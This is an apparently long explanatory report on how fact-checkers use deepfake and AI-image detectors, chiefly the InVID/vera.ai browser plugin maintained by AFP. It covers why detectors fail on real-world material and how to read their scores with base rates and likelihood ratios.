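The InVID project celebrated when the plugin passed 1,000 users. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, gives more than 2,700, a figure from the plans for WeVerify. Deutsche Welle reported 57,000 weekly users at the beginning of February 2022, and Teyssou and colleagues give 150,000 for early September 2025, based on Chrome store data. Deutsche Welle's *Completing vera.ai* gives more than 160,000 for early 2026, after the last of the three grants had ended.

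A "weekly user" in these figures is probably someone who has the plugin installed in a browser they used that week, whether or not they opened the plugin. Use appears much lighter in the logs. Keyframe extraction is the most used feature after image search, and *Evaluation report* (Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, 2025) lists a little over 47,000 keyframe requests for the first six months of 2025, or about 1,800 a week. With 150,000 weekly users, that would be about one request a week for every 80 users.

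Image searches could explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it. The extension is also open to everyone, so its users include teachers, students and other members of the public as well as verifiers. The number of professionals who use it regularly is unknown, but would be more useful than the number of installations for comparing it with other tools.

There is still good evidence of regular professional use. AFP surveyed users in the summer of 2025, starting at Global Fact, the main annual fact-checking conference, and 72 people replied. Most came from organisations such as AFP, Al Jazeera, the German news agency dpa, Lead Stories and Deutsche Welle. About 61% said they used the plugin often or a lot, and 47 of the 72 named keyframes as the most useful tool for their daily work. People who like a tool are more likely to answer a survey about it, and AFP was asking about its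 own product. But in separate tests with 21 people, mostly from broadcasters and universities, participants also described extracting keyframes as a mandatory first step in checking a video.

### How much of this is AI detection?

Probably very little of the plugin's use is AI detection, partly because AFP restricts access to the detectors. Anyone can extract keyframes, but most of the tools developed in vera.ai are available only to people who register as journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or members of a few similar groups. Bellingcat, an investigative group that publishes a guide to such tools, advises readers to apply with a professional email address. AFP restricted access because it wanted to stop people who make fakes from studying the detectors and had to limit the load on the partners' servers.

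By autumn 2025, 1,388 people had registered, up from 80 two years earlier but still under 1% of the weekly users. The detector for AI-generated images received 511 queries in its first two months of testing, in late 2023. Its use later grew, and by July 2025 queries had come from more than 6,000 internet addresses. Someone who works from home, at the office and on the road will usually have several addresses, so this figure is not a count of people.

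AFP also held back its most sensitive detectors. It gave new models to the project's own members first and released them to outside users only if the models rarely flagged real photographs as fake. Near the end of the project, AFP's team checked the origins of pictures that TrueMedia had collected from social media, then tested the models on them. LDM was the main model that ordinary registered users could run.

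| Model | AI-made images caught, of 535 | Real images wrongly flagged, of 336 |
|---|---|---|
| LDM | 91 (17%) | 3 (0.9%) |
| DINO-multiGen | 347 (65%) | 19 (5.7%) |
| B-Free | 358 (67%) | 47 (14%) |

The models gave errors on some pictures that were too large or too small, so the share of fakes caught may be somewhat too low. But Viginum, a French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, found much the same pattern in a test of 2,691 pictures. LDM caught 20% of the fakes and flagged 2% of the real pictures, while the most accurate of the newer models caught 65% and flagged 5%.

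AFP gave users a detector that missed about five fakes in six because the alternatives would have wrongly flagged more real photographs. This was a defensible choice for a news agency whose photographers supply pictures to the world's media, since several of the rejected models had labelled genuine AFP photographs as fake.

Fact-checkers used the released model to help debunk images from a disinformation campaign against protesting farmers in India. AFP and GhanaFact, a fact-checking site in Ghana, both published checks that featured its results. So at least one newsroom outside the research partnership has occasionally used its AI detector, which is a fairly small exception to the pattern Solopova found.

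Some fact-checkers used the plugin in ways its makers had not intended. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to enlarge the crowd in a photograph from Detroit. The Observers, a fact-checking team at the broadcaster France 24, ran the photograph through the plugin and cited the result as a clue that it was unlikely to be AI-generated. Other footage confirmed that the photograph was genuine. But the plugin's model misses most fakes and would give most of them a similar result, so its result here was almost no evidence of authenticity. AFP's team says it designed the plugin to expose fakes, not to confirm that a picture is authentic.

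A more sensitive model could have done damage here. One of the experimental models that AFP had kept from the public wrongly flagged the Harris photograph as AI-generated. An American academic group's detector made the same mistake in public. Its verdict caused confusion for about 24 hours, until a human review led to its withdrawal.

The plugin's deepfake video detector fared worse. At Global Fact in Seoul in June 2023, a prominent speaker showed fact-checkers that it could not detect a well-known deepfake of the actor Morgan Freeman. The detector was trained to find swapped faces, but the Freeman video used a different technique that altered lip movements. After researchers retrained it, the detector improved on face swaps but still flagged blurred background faces in genuine footage from the Kremlin and a Trump rally.

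In July 2025 the same detector flagged two videos of a Palestinian journalist covered in blood after an attack on a café in Gaza. People online were already accusing the journalist of staging the scene, but the detector looks for swapped faces, which nobody had suggested the videos contained. Although the detector had reached AFP's newsroom, the agency's research team strongly advised the fact-checking editor not to use the results as proof. Publishing them could have given the accusation false scientific support.

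### Why did this tool last?

One explanation for the plugin's success is that its most popular tools work on almost any file. Most misleading videos on social media are old clips with false captions, and keyframe extraction is as useful for these as for AI-generated videos. Assembler, Video Authenticator and Digger concentrated on detecting manipulation, so they could not help with much of a fact-checker's work.

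The plugin must also benefit from running in the browser. A fact-checker can right-click a suspicious picture without opening another program or asking an IT department to set up a server. AFP's role as maintainer may also have helped, as may the renewed funding, which gave the plugin most of nine years to improve.

It is hard to separate these explanations by comparing the plugin with other projects, because the plugin had all the advantages at once. Comparing the tools inside it is more informative, since they share a browser extension, a maintainer and a series of grants, yet users in AFP's survey rated them very differently. Keyframes scored 4.44 out of 5, the detector for AI-generated images 3.44, the deepfake video detector 3.22 and a tool that estimates a photograph's location 3.02.

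The last three use AI to infer something that the verifier then has to confirm, whereas keyframes give the verifier material to work with. Restricted access explains some of the difference in how often people use the tools, but it is less likely to explain why people who had tried the detectors liked them less. The scores therefore favour the first explanation, that keyframes are more useful than detectors for checking videos.

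The plugin also needed regular updates to keep running, because the platforms it relied on kept changing. In July 2023, new restrictions at X disabled its tool for analysing how posts spread. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, the service that most of the Nordic fact-checkers had named in 2022, which cut off the data for another of the plugin's tools. AFP's developers rebuilt the analysis to work with data that users collect themselves. They released ten versions of the plugin between April 2024 and August 2025, and a feedback button sends users' complaints to the team's chat channel.

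AFP dropped the Firefox version of the plugin and kept the Chrome one because maintaining two sets of code was too much work. Users still complain that the plugin cannot open some links, especially from Facebook. A tool without a permanent team would probably have stopped working within a year or two, however popular it was.

The other tools failed even though newsrooms were involved. AFP also tested Assembler, and Deutsche Welle was a full partner in Digger. The plugin differs in that AFP controls it, employs its developers, and can decide not to release a model. Truly Media is some evidence that newsroom control matters, since Deutsche Welle co-owns it and Teyssou and colleagues report that major newsrooms use it. Like the plugin, it is mainly a place to collect and check material, with detectors added later. Deutsche Welle's stake in Truly Media may be why its representative did not mention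 InVID to Solopova.

The role of funding is harder to judge, because funding helped tools succeed and success also attracted funding. WeVerify's plans already listed the plugin's 2,700 users as testers for the project's results. Digger also fell short despite several years of work. AFP has promised to keep maintaining the plugin without charge now that vera.ai is over, and user figures from early 2026 suggest that the plugin has survived the first few months. The future of its detectors is less certain, because they rely on the research partners' servers.

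### Which tools got how far?

The table gives the furthest of the four stages, from published code to routine use, for which there is evidence.

| Tool | Furthest stage | What is known about its use |
|---|---|---|
| Assembler | Trial access | Several newsrooms tested it; its end is undocumented |
| Video Authenticator | Trial access | Offered through Reality Defender 2020; its fate is undocumented |
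| Digger | Trial access | Deutsche Welle could not fully adopt it |
| SemaFor detectors | Published code | DARPA's catalogue is aimed at researchers and industry |
| DeFake | Trial access | Journalists tried it in research sessions |
| Plugin: image search and keyframes | Routine use | Many fact-checkers use keyframes in daily work |
| Plugin: AI image detector | Occasional use | Several published fact-checks cite it |
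| Plugin: deepfake video detector | Trial access | AFP's own team advised against relying on it in a disputed case |

Projects often count something other than the tools that reached newsrooms. vera.ai aimed to build more than ten new or improved AI components into the plugin and Truly Media, and it managed 23. That is a real engineering achievement, but a component can be in the plugin and still be closed to everyone outside the project. *And that's a wrap!*, by the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, lists the synthetic speech detector as available only in Truly Media, which newsrooms have to apply to join. A local reporter with a recording like the one from Pikesville would not have found the detector in the free plugin.

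Some of vera.ai's output was never meant for newsrooms. Deutsche Welle stresses that vera.ai was a research project and that advancing the research mattered as much as finished products. One experiment sent out alerts about posts that suspicious accounts were sharing in a coordinated way. When fact-checkers and researchers reviewed 134 of the items, they found only three that could be fact-checked. The alerts were still useful for research because they helped researchers understand how such networks behave.

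There appears to be no census of detection tools built in research partnerships, so the share that reached verifiers is unknown. The best-known tools are a poor sample because large companies and agencies launched most of them and journalists covered the launches. Failures are easy to miss because few organisations announce that they have stopped maintaining a program, and project websites often disappear when funding ends. But a detector that one newsroom uses and never mentions in a published check would be just as hard to find.

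## Why do detectors fail on the material verifiers see?

The detector that AFP released to its plugin's users missed about five fakes in six, yet researchers usually publish detectors with nearly perfect scores. In *LAION-Mobile* (September 2026), von Stryk and Keuper tested twelve detectors on newer pictures. For eleven of them, the developers had reported an AUC on test images they had chosen themselves, and ten of those scores were 0.94 or higher. On 10,000 images from a 2026 dataset, the best of the twelve scored 0.624, and five did worse than guessing.

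### Shortcuts in the training files

The easiest way to separate the fakes from the real files in a training set may be by file format rather than by signs of AI generation. Suppose researchers download real photographs from the web as JPEGs, then generate the fakes themselves and save them in a format that keeps every pixel. JPEG saves space by simplifying the picture in small square blocks, so only the real photographs carry the faint grid this leaves.

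In training, the model can get almost every answer right by treating the JPEG compression grid as a sign of a real photograph, so training does little to teach it how AI-made pictures differ. The test files come from the same collection, so the shortcut works on them too and the model scores very well. In a newsroom, nearly every suspicious picture is a JPEG, so the grid doesn't show whether it is real or AI-made.

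Several research datasets have had this flaw. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) describes some in which all the real images were JPEGs and all the generated ones were in a lossless format. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues showed in *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) that detectors learn from such accidental differences. In GenImage, a popular dataset of over a million images, the real and generated images differed in compression and size. When the researchers removed these differences, detectors handled JPEG compression much better, and their scores on unfamiliar generators changed considerably. Earlier rankings of detectors may therefore have partly measured how well each one exploited file formats.

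Detectors can also use subject matter as a shortcut, for instance if most of the fakes are portraits and most of the real pictures are landscapes. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) describes a fix for each problem. Researchers can compress the fakes to about the same quality as the real pictures, and generate each fake from an automatic description of a real picture so that both groups show similar scenes.

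*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that used both repairs and ran alongside the NTIRE deepfake contest. One AI model described each real photograph in detail, another rewrote the description as a short prompt, and up to three image generators each made a picture from the prompt. The organisers then matched the fakes to the photographs in resolution, shape and JPEG quality.

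Von Stryk and Keuper took their 10,000 images from this dataset, so the twelve detectors could no longer rely on format or subject, which probably explains part of the collapse. The fakes were not even the newest available, because the organisers had saved images from recent commercial generators, such as Google's Nano Banana, for the validation and test sets. Those two sets contained about 9,000 real photographs in total. The portion that von Stryk and Keuper sampled had almost 18,000, so most of it must have come from the training set, whose fakes were made with 20 open-source generators.

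### New generators leave different traces

Even a detector trained on well-matched files learns to recognize images only from the generators in its training set. Many image generators work on a small, compressed version of the picture and enlarge it at the end. This leaves a regular pattern, usually too faint to see, that depends on the generator's design. A detector can learn one generator's pattern very well and still miss another's. CNNDetection, one of the twelve detectors in *LAION-Mobile*, scored a perfect 1.000 on images from ProGAN, a generator published in 2018, but 0.471 on the 2026 dataset.

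The problem also affects much newer detectors. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested a detector made by their own company, BitMind, on 21 image generators. Its AUC was at least 0.999 on 18 of them, but only 0.856 on one called Hourglass. Hourglass produces full-size pixels directly, without a final enlarging step, and Miyachi and Uys suspect that their detector relies partly on traces of that step. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the detector easily caught images from three other generators that also lack the step. It may have been trained on too few images of Hourglass's type.

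### Platforms remove the traces

By the time a verifier sees a picture, a platform has usually shrunk and compressed it, and other users may have reposted it as a screenshot. Each step discards fine detail, which contains many of the traces that detectors use.

Pirogov and Artemev (2025), who work at the online identity-checking company Sumsub, tested six detectors in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*. They made more than 500,000 fake images with two popular face-swapping programs, and they report that fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 0.60. They then compressed the images, shrank them to 128 pixels or sharpened the faces with an AI program, as a fraudster might.

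SBI, one of the better detectors, looks for the seams and mismatched colours left when a program blends one face into another picture. In the figures that Miyachi and Uys reproduce, its AUC was 0.857 on the original images, 0.747 after compression and 0.361 after shrinking, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. But another detector, MAT, improved from 0.800 to 0.892 when the images were compressed. The effect depends on which details a detector uses, so a verifier cannot assume that a poor copy always makes the score too low.

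A robustness test can also make compression look almost harmless if the files were already degraded before the test. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on political images and videos from social media. About 87% of the images were 480p or 720p, far below what a modern phone records. Compressing, blurring or rotating the files changed most detectors' scores by less than a tenth. Lin and colleagues think this is because the platforms had already done most of the damage.

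Lin and colleagues also compared their files with the pictures researchers normally use. They subtracted a smoothed copy of each picture to isolate its noise, then measured how much of the noise was coarse and how much was fine. The social media fakes differed clearly from laboratory fakes, and the real pictures also differed from laboratory ones. The laboratory photographs included sharp, high-resolution portraits and celebrity pictures from a dataset released in 2015. The comparison is rough because it used only a few dozen real items from social media, but it suggests that many detectors learned from unrepresentative real pictures as well as outdated fakes.

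### Do phones make real photographs look fake?

Real photographs have changed too, because a modern phone may combine several exposures and use neural networks to remove noise and sharpen the result. A detector that reacts to any trace of a neural network could therefore flag an ordinary snapshot. Keuper made this argument in an earlier paper, and *LAION-Mobile* was an attempt to test it on a large scale.

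Von Stryk and Keuper collected 935,399 phone photographs from the web and tested the detectors on a sample of 9,115, except for one very slow detector, which they tested on 738. They counted a photograph as real if a camera had captured the scene, however much the phone had processed it. For each detector, they set the threshold so that it misclassified equal shares of fake and real images.

The share of phone photographs a detector flagged depended heavily on which images were used to set its threshold. UnivFD, one of the better detectors, flagged 0.2% of them with a threshold set on older AI images and 39.1% with one set on the 2026 dataset. With thresholds set on the 2026 dataset, the twelve detectors flagged between 17% and 91%. CNNDetection had the lowest rate, but it could not tell recent fakes from real pictures.

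These figures are alarming for anyone checking photographs of an attack, but phone processing does not seem to be the main cause. Von Stryk and Keuper compared phones that process pictures heavily with phones that use no neural processing. Heavy processing was associated with more false alarms for two detectors, fewer for four, and no clear difference for the other six. Some detectors may treat camera noise as a sign of AI, which would make them less likely to flag pictures from phones that remove it.

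The question is still open for current phones. Most of the photographs came from models released before 2018, and of the photographs from phones with a known release date, only 212 came from phones released in 2021 or later. Those newer phones take most of the pictures that verifiers now receive, and they also alter their pictures the most.

### Deepfakes that people wanted checked

The tests so far used researchers' own fakes or a fairly narrow kind of real one. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used files that people had already found suspicious. Most of the researchers worked at TrueMedia, the non-profit whose detector Deutsche Welle had praised. TrueMedia opened its website to journalists and fact-checkers in April 2024 and to everyone in September. Users submitted links and files, and the team added posts that X users had marked as possibly manipulated. The collection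 has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, with speech in 52 languages.

Seven people labelled the files. They looked for originals with reverse image search, read published fact-checks and checked for signs such as lips that did not match the speech. They left out files they could not settle, as well as images and videos without a realistic human face, so a clip like the one of the burning airliner would not have qualified.

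Chandra and colleagues then tested three open-source models for each medium, using the code and settings their developers had published. They retrained the same models on 60% of the collection and tested them on the other 40%. They also tested 22 commercial models from seven companies. The companies' contracts did not allow the researchers to say which company got which score. The table gives the range of AUCs for the open-source models and the AUC of the best commercial one.

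| | Developers' own test sets | *Deepfake-Eval-2024* | After retraining | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.56–0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.56–0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report average falls in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The audio and image figures agree with the scores they list for each model, but the video scores give an average fall of about 41%. All of these falls are worse than the percentages suggest, because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A detector whose AUC falls by 50%, from 1 to 0.5, can no longer tell fakes from real files.

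The best commercial models classified 78% of videos, 89% of recordings and 82% of images correctly. The audio figure is probably too high, because commercial detectors helped decide some of the labels. Good impressionists can sound like a cloned voice, so when the labellers had no source to rely on, they called a recording fake only if they could hear something wrong and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

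No commercial model reached 90% accuracy, which Chandra and colleagues treat as a minimum for trained people because their labellers disagreed with each other on fewer than 10% of files. But labellers can agree and still be wrong, and these labellers could look up the original, while the detectors had only the file. The test also leaves out the files the labellers gave up on, where a detector would be most useful.

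### Political deepfakes

Lin and colleagues, at Purdue University, used a narrower collection of 232 images and 173 videos, mostly about American politics, posted between 2018 and September 2025. Ten hired annotators judged each item by eye. Specialists in political deepfakes then checked every item that the annotators had not clearly agreed on or that any annotator had called real.

The researchers tested twelve academic detectors. The best detector on images had an AUC of 0.748, and a different detector did best on videos, with 0.737. Three detectors from SemaFor, the US military programme, did worse, with AUCs of 0.30 to 0.57 on images and 0.51 to 0.66 on videos. Their developers built them for an earlier generation of AI images, and one classified 99.4% of the fake images as real.

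Commercial tools did much better on images. Four of the nine had an AUC between 0.94 and 0.97: Is It AI, Reality Defender, AI or Not, and Hive. The other five ranged from 0.39 to 0.86. Only three commercial tools could handle video, and the best, Hive, scored 0.780.

Hive missed about two thirds of the fake videos in Lin and colleagues' test and wrongly flagged only three of the real ones. The researchers report a "false acceptance rate" of 65.96% for Hive on videos, which they interpret to mean that Hive often called real videos fake. But in their tables a model that calls everything fake has a rate of 0%, so the rate must be the share of fakes that a detector accepts as real. Their accuracy figures also fit a test with 141 fake videos and 32 real ones, and 65.96% is 93 out of 141.

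The small number of real items is a more serious problem. The text gives 18 real images and 27 real videos, but the commercial results fit 32 of each. The academic detectors could only score images with a face, and their results fit just 15 real images. With so few, changing one real image's score can move the AUC by almost seven percentage points. The study is good evidence that the academic detectors were weak on this material, but it has too few real items to show reliably which was best.

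Some of the apparent failures may also come from how "fake" was defined. Lin and colleagues counted memes, cartoons and simple Photoshop edits as fake, so a detector that correctly found no AI in a cheapfake would have lost marks. A fact-checker might well want such an item flagged, but the detector's developers had never promised to flag it.

### The picture in 2026

In July 2026, *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 models on the same 100 images, chosen to be difficult. The 79 fakes include face swaps on genuine selfies, still frames from AI video generators and real photographs edited with a phone's AI tools. Most of the images are also tiny, with 78 measuring 256 pixels or less on the longer side.

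| Type of model | Number tested | Median AUC | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial detectors | 5 | 0.900 | 0.979 (Neural Defend) |
| General-purpose AI models | 7 | 0.632 | 0.791 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Open-source detectors | 24 | 0.566 | 0.866 (DRCT) |

The median open-source detector did about as well as the open-source image models in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. But the best one, an academic detector called DRCT, outscored every general-purpose model and one of the commercial services. A newsroom that picked an open-source detector at random would probably get a bad one, but it might find one worth using if it could test them on its own material.

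Detectors with a good AUC did not always give useful answers. Lead Stories tried tools including Hive, TruthScan and Sightengine on the airliner video without getting a strong signal. In Deshmukh and colleagues' test, these three caught only 30%, 35% and 25% of the fakes at the standard threshold, although none flagged a real picture. If they miss fake videos as often, the lack of a strong signal was very weak evidence that the airliner video was real.

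This test was also small, with only 21 real images, and the researchers ran each model once. They describe it as a stress test, not an estimate of everyday accuracy. The gap between the commercial and open-source medians is large enough to take seriously, but the test can't reliably rank models with similar scores.

General-purpose AI models did much better on the political deepfakes. Lin and colleagues asked ten of them for a score from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 reached an AUC of 0.966 on images and 0.853 on videos, higher than any of the commercial detectors. In *VendorBench-100*, an OpenAI model reached only 0.621. The two tests used different model versions and images, so their results are hard to compare directly.

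A general-purpose model's knowledge of the world may partly explain the gap. Many of the political fakes dated from 2023 and 2024, and the press had covered some of them widely. A model that has information showing a politician was never arrested doesn't need to find traces of AI in a picture of the arrest. The face swaps in *VendorBench-100* show ordinary people, about whom a model would have no information. If this explanation is right, general-purpose models will be most helpful with famous subjects and old hoaxes, which fact-checkers can usually debunk by searching.

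### How much does retraining help?

The retraining results in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* suggest that outdated training is a large part of the problem. The audio models improved most. The AUC of one, AASIST, rose from 0.43 to 0.91 with no change to its design. Two video detectors had been 21% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models (which turn random noise into a picture step by step) than on other clips. Retraining cut that gap to 5%.

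All but one of the image models hardly improved. Chandra and colleagues thought that the collection had too few images to retrain such large models, and that detection might need new kinds of model as well as better data.

In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025), Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, graduate students at Georgia Tech, found that neither was necessary for a large improvement. They returned to the simplest of the three image models, which takes a network already trained to recognise objects in ordinary pictures and adds one layer that sorts pictures into real and fake. In the original test, the model had classified 63% of images correctly, barely more than the 61% it would have got by calling every image fake.

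The students had the same 1,161 images to work with and set 116 of them aside for choosing the settings. But they retrained the whole network instead of only the last layer, using small steps of varying size. They also tried several starting networks. The best two versions classified 81% of the test images correctly, one percentage point below the best commercial model. A version built on ResNet-50, a network design from 2015, reached 79%.

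This was a gain of 18 percentage points without any new data. People usually call this better tuning, although retraining the whole network is a bigger change than that suggests. The gain also suggests that the commercial companies' lead on images in the original comparison may have come less from secret methods than from careful training on suitable pictures.

Castaneda et al. and Chandra et al. both tested their retrained models on files from the same year and the same sources as the training files. The training files included recent examples of most of the generators the models had to detect. A newsroom that retrained a detector in December would have to use it on the following year's fakes, and these results cannot show how well it would work on them.

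BitMind keeps retraining its detector. The company takes part in a continuous competition that pays some participants to generate fakes and others to submit detectors. Those who generate fakes earn more for fakes that the current detectors miss. BitMind uses the winning detectors and the new fakes to build its own product, and it keeps a dated copy of each version.

Miyachi and Uys ran three of these versions on fakes from recent generators, none of which the oldest version had seen in training.

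| | November 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (AUC) | 0.842 | 0.891 | 0.902 |
| Video (AUC) | 0.864 | 0.904 | 0.936 |

The later versions had trained on other output from the same generators, which is the purpose of updating them. They may also have differed in design, so newer data might not explain the whole gain. A second test ran the April version on fakes that the competition had produced more than two months after that version was finished. It caught 92% of the images and 80% of the videos. This suggests that a detector does not go out of date within weeks, although the test included no real files and so could not measure false alarms.

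Miyachi and Uys tested their own product and took rival detectors' scores from other people's papers, though they do publish their testing code and several unflattering results. The contest entries that Gushchin and colleagues describe followed a similar strategy on a larger scale. One team, MICV, trained on millions of images, including output from commercial generators, and damaged many of them the way platforms do. Another, Ant International, combined two very large models that together process about two images a second and need 78 gigabytes of graphics memory, which few newsrooms have.

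### What is left when the training is fresh

Testing a 2026 detector on fakes from 2024 helps show how much of the problem comes from outdated training. BitMind's April 2026 version had an AUC of 0.915 on the images in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* and 0.822 on the videos. But when Miyachi and Uys set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged only 1% of real files, it caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos. Outdated training is unlikely to explain why it missed three quarters of the fake videos, because the generators behind them were at least a year old by April 2026.

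The scores on this collection give a rough estimate of how much of the failure retraining can fix. Among the open-source image models, the best AUC without retraining was 0.56, which is 0.44 short of perfect. The students' best model reached 0.89, closing about three quarters of that gap. For audio, retraining raised the best score from 0.58 to 0.92, closing about four fifths of the gap, though the labels may inflate that figure. For video, it raised the best score from 0.63 to 0.82, closing only about half. Most of the failure on images and audio therefore appears to come from outdated or poorly chosen training, while around half of the video problem remains after retraining. These estimates probably overstate the benefit of retraining, since the test files came from the same year as the training files.

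Small edits account for some of the remaining failures. Chandra and colleagues found that video detectors were 31% less accurate when only some of the faces in a video were fake, and still 17% less accurate after retraining. For changes to objects, places or bodies, the gap grew from 17% to 35% after retraining, presumably because retraining helped more with other videos. BitMind's image detector, at its standard threshold, caught only about half of the pictures in which a program had redrawn part of a real photograph. It gave most of these pictures higher scores than real ones, so a lower threshold would have caught more, but a single score for the whole picture doesn't show which part is fake.

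Detectors also do worse on damaged files. BitMind's detector scored 0.936 on Sumsub's face swaps, but 0.799 after the files were shrunk. For one face-swapping program, on one set of faces, shrinking lowered the score to 0.509, almost the same as guessing. In audio, the retrained models in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* were 18% less accurate on recordings with background music, which deepfake makers often add. Developers can recover some of the loss by training on damaged files, as the NTIRE teams did, but training can't help if a platform has removed every trace that distinguished a fake.

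Failures that occur because a detector is out of date are easier to fix, but each new generator can make the detector out of date again. Somebody then has to collect new fakes, label them and retrain the model. A research partnership that ends after delivering a detector has usually not planned for this work.

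## What does a detector's score prove?

Suppose a newsroom has an up-to-date detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real files. If a fact-checker runs a video through it and it flags the video as fake, the chance that the video is fake can be very different from 90%. The 90% is the share of fakes that the detector flags, but the fact-checker needs to know the share of flagged files that are fake.

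### From error rates to a probability

Interpreting a detector's score requires the base rate, the share of fakes among the files the desk checks. If 10 files in 1,000 are fake, a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real files will flag 9 fakes and 99 real files. Only 9 of the 108 flagged files, about 8%, are fake.

The same reasoning works for any detector. Let *d* be the share of fakes it catches, *f* its false positive rate and *b* the base rate. Fakes that the detector flags make up *db* of all the files, and real files that it flags make up *f*(1 − *b*), so

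chance that a flagged file is fake = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

| Fakes per 1,000 files | Fakes flagged | Real files flagged | Chance that a flagged file is fake | Chance that an unflagged file is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 90 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 50 | 90% | 10% |

For this detector, the tempting answer of 90% is right only when half the files are fake, as they were in Facebook's test sets.

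A platform that scans every upload probably has a lower base rate than any in the table. If one upload in 1,000 is a deepfake, fewer than 1% of the uploads this detector flags will be fake. The detector may still be useful, because reviewers will find fakes about nine times as often among flagged uploads as among uploads picked at random.

Files reach a fact-checking desk because somebody already doubts them, so the share of fakes is much higher. Of the 871 TrueMedia pictures on which AFP compared its models, 61% were AI-made, although the set included only pictures whose origin AFP could establish. A reverse image search weeds out many old clips with false captions, which are real footage. A desk that searches before running a detector therefore probably has a higher share of fakes among the remaining files.

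### A score as one piece of evidence

The calculation is easier with odds. If 10% of files are fake, the odds that a file is fake are 1 to 9. This detector is nine times as likely to flag a fake as a real file, so a flag multiplies the odds by 9. That makes them even, which matches the 50% in the table.

The multiplier, *d*/*f*, is called the likelihood ratio. It depends only on how the detector behaves on fake and real files, so two desks with different base rates can use the same ratio if they check similar material. Other evidence has a ratio too. A terminal roofline that doesn't match photographs of the airport would be extremely rare in genuine footage, so its ratio would be far above 9.

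A full score carries more information than a flag, which treats 0.51 and 0.99 alike. The likelihood ratio for a particular score is how common that score is among fakes divided by how common it is among real files. A ratio of 1 favours neither answer, and a ratio of 3 supports "fake" three to one. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (Negroni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental audio detector that reports its results as likelihood ratios. The paper cites European forensic guidelines that reserve "extremely strong" support for ratios above a million.

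Deepfake detectors fall far short of that. The table gives the ratios for several of the tests described earlier and shows how much each result would change a verifier's estimate from a starting point of 50%.

| Detector and test | Fakes caught | Real files flagged | Ratio for a flag | Chance of a fake after a flag | Chance of a fake after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of twelve on 2026 images (von Stryk and Keuper) | 13.5% | 5% | 2.7 | 73% | 48% |
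| LDM on AFP's images | 17% | 0.9% | 19 | 95% | 46% |
| DINO-multiGen on AFP's images | 65% | 5.7% | 11 | 92% | 27% |
| B-Free on AFP's images | 67% | 14% | 4.8 | 83% | 28% |
| BitMind on 2024 images | 58% | 1% | 58 | 98% | 30% |
| BitMind on 2024 videos | 24% | 1% | 24 | 96% | 43% |

If a tenth of the pictures a verifier checks are fake, a flag from the best of von Stryk and Keuper's detectors would raise the chance that a picture is fake from 10% to only 23%. With a stricter threshold that flagged 1% of real images, the best detector caught 3.8% of the fakes, so a fake was 3.8 times as likely to be flagged as a real image. These figures are optimistic because von Stryk and Keuper set the thresholds using the correct labels for the same images.

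AFP's decision to release LDM looks better in this table than it did by the share of fakes caught, because a flag from LDM was stronger evidence of a fake than a flag from either of the other two models AFP compared. But LDM's ratio of 19 rests on only three false alarms, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to about 90. In Viginum's larger test, LDM's ratio was about 10 and the most accurate newer model's was about 13.

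### How strong does the evidence have to be?

Where to set the threshold depends partly on which mistake would do more harm. In court cases, as Negroni and colleagues describe, the forensic examiner reports the likelihood ratio and the court sets the threshold, taking into account the other evidence and the harm each kind of error would do. In a newsroom, the developer could supply the ratio and the editor could set the threshold in the same way.

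Under the standard rule for such decisions, an editor should treat a file as fake when

likelihood ratio > (cost of rejecting a real file / cost of accepting a fake) × (odds that the file is real)

Suppose an editor thinks discarding genuine footage of an attack would be five times as bad as publishing a forgery. If half of such files are fake, the editor needs evidence with a ratio above 5 to justify discarding a file. If only a tenth are fake, the ratio must be above 45, which only BitMind's image detector exceeds in the table. With a weaker detector, the editor can get above 45 by adding other evidence, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way.

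### What does "80% fake" mean?

Most tools don't report likelihood ratios. The EBU describes the image detector in AFP's plugin as giving "the likelihood of an image being AI-generated", and commercial tools show similar percentages. A score of 80% means a four-in-five chance that an item is fake only if the tool is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of items with that score are fake. Users will naturally read the score that way whether or not the tool is calibrated.

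A detector can rank fakes above real files and still be poorly calibrated. If it gave every fake a score of 0.3 and every real file 0.1, its AUC would be a perfect 1, but a user who applied the usual threshold of 0.5 would miss every fake. Some of the detectors that Deshmukh and colleagues tested had a milder version of this problem.

A calibrated score also depends on the share of fakes in the files used to calibrate it. If half of those files were fake, a score of 80% means that a fake file is four times as likely as a real one to get that score. At a desk where a tenth of the files are fake, a file with the same score has only a 31% chance of being fake. Users can't make this correction if the tool doesn't disclose the mix of files behind its percentages. GIJN, an international network of investigative journalists, warns that most online detection tools reveal too little about their development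 for users to judge the results.

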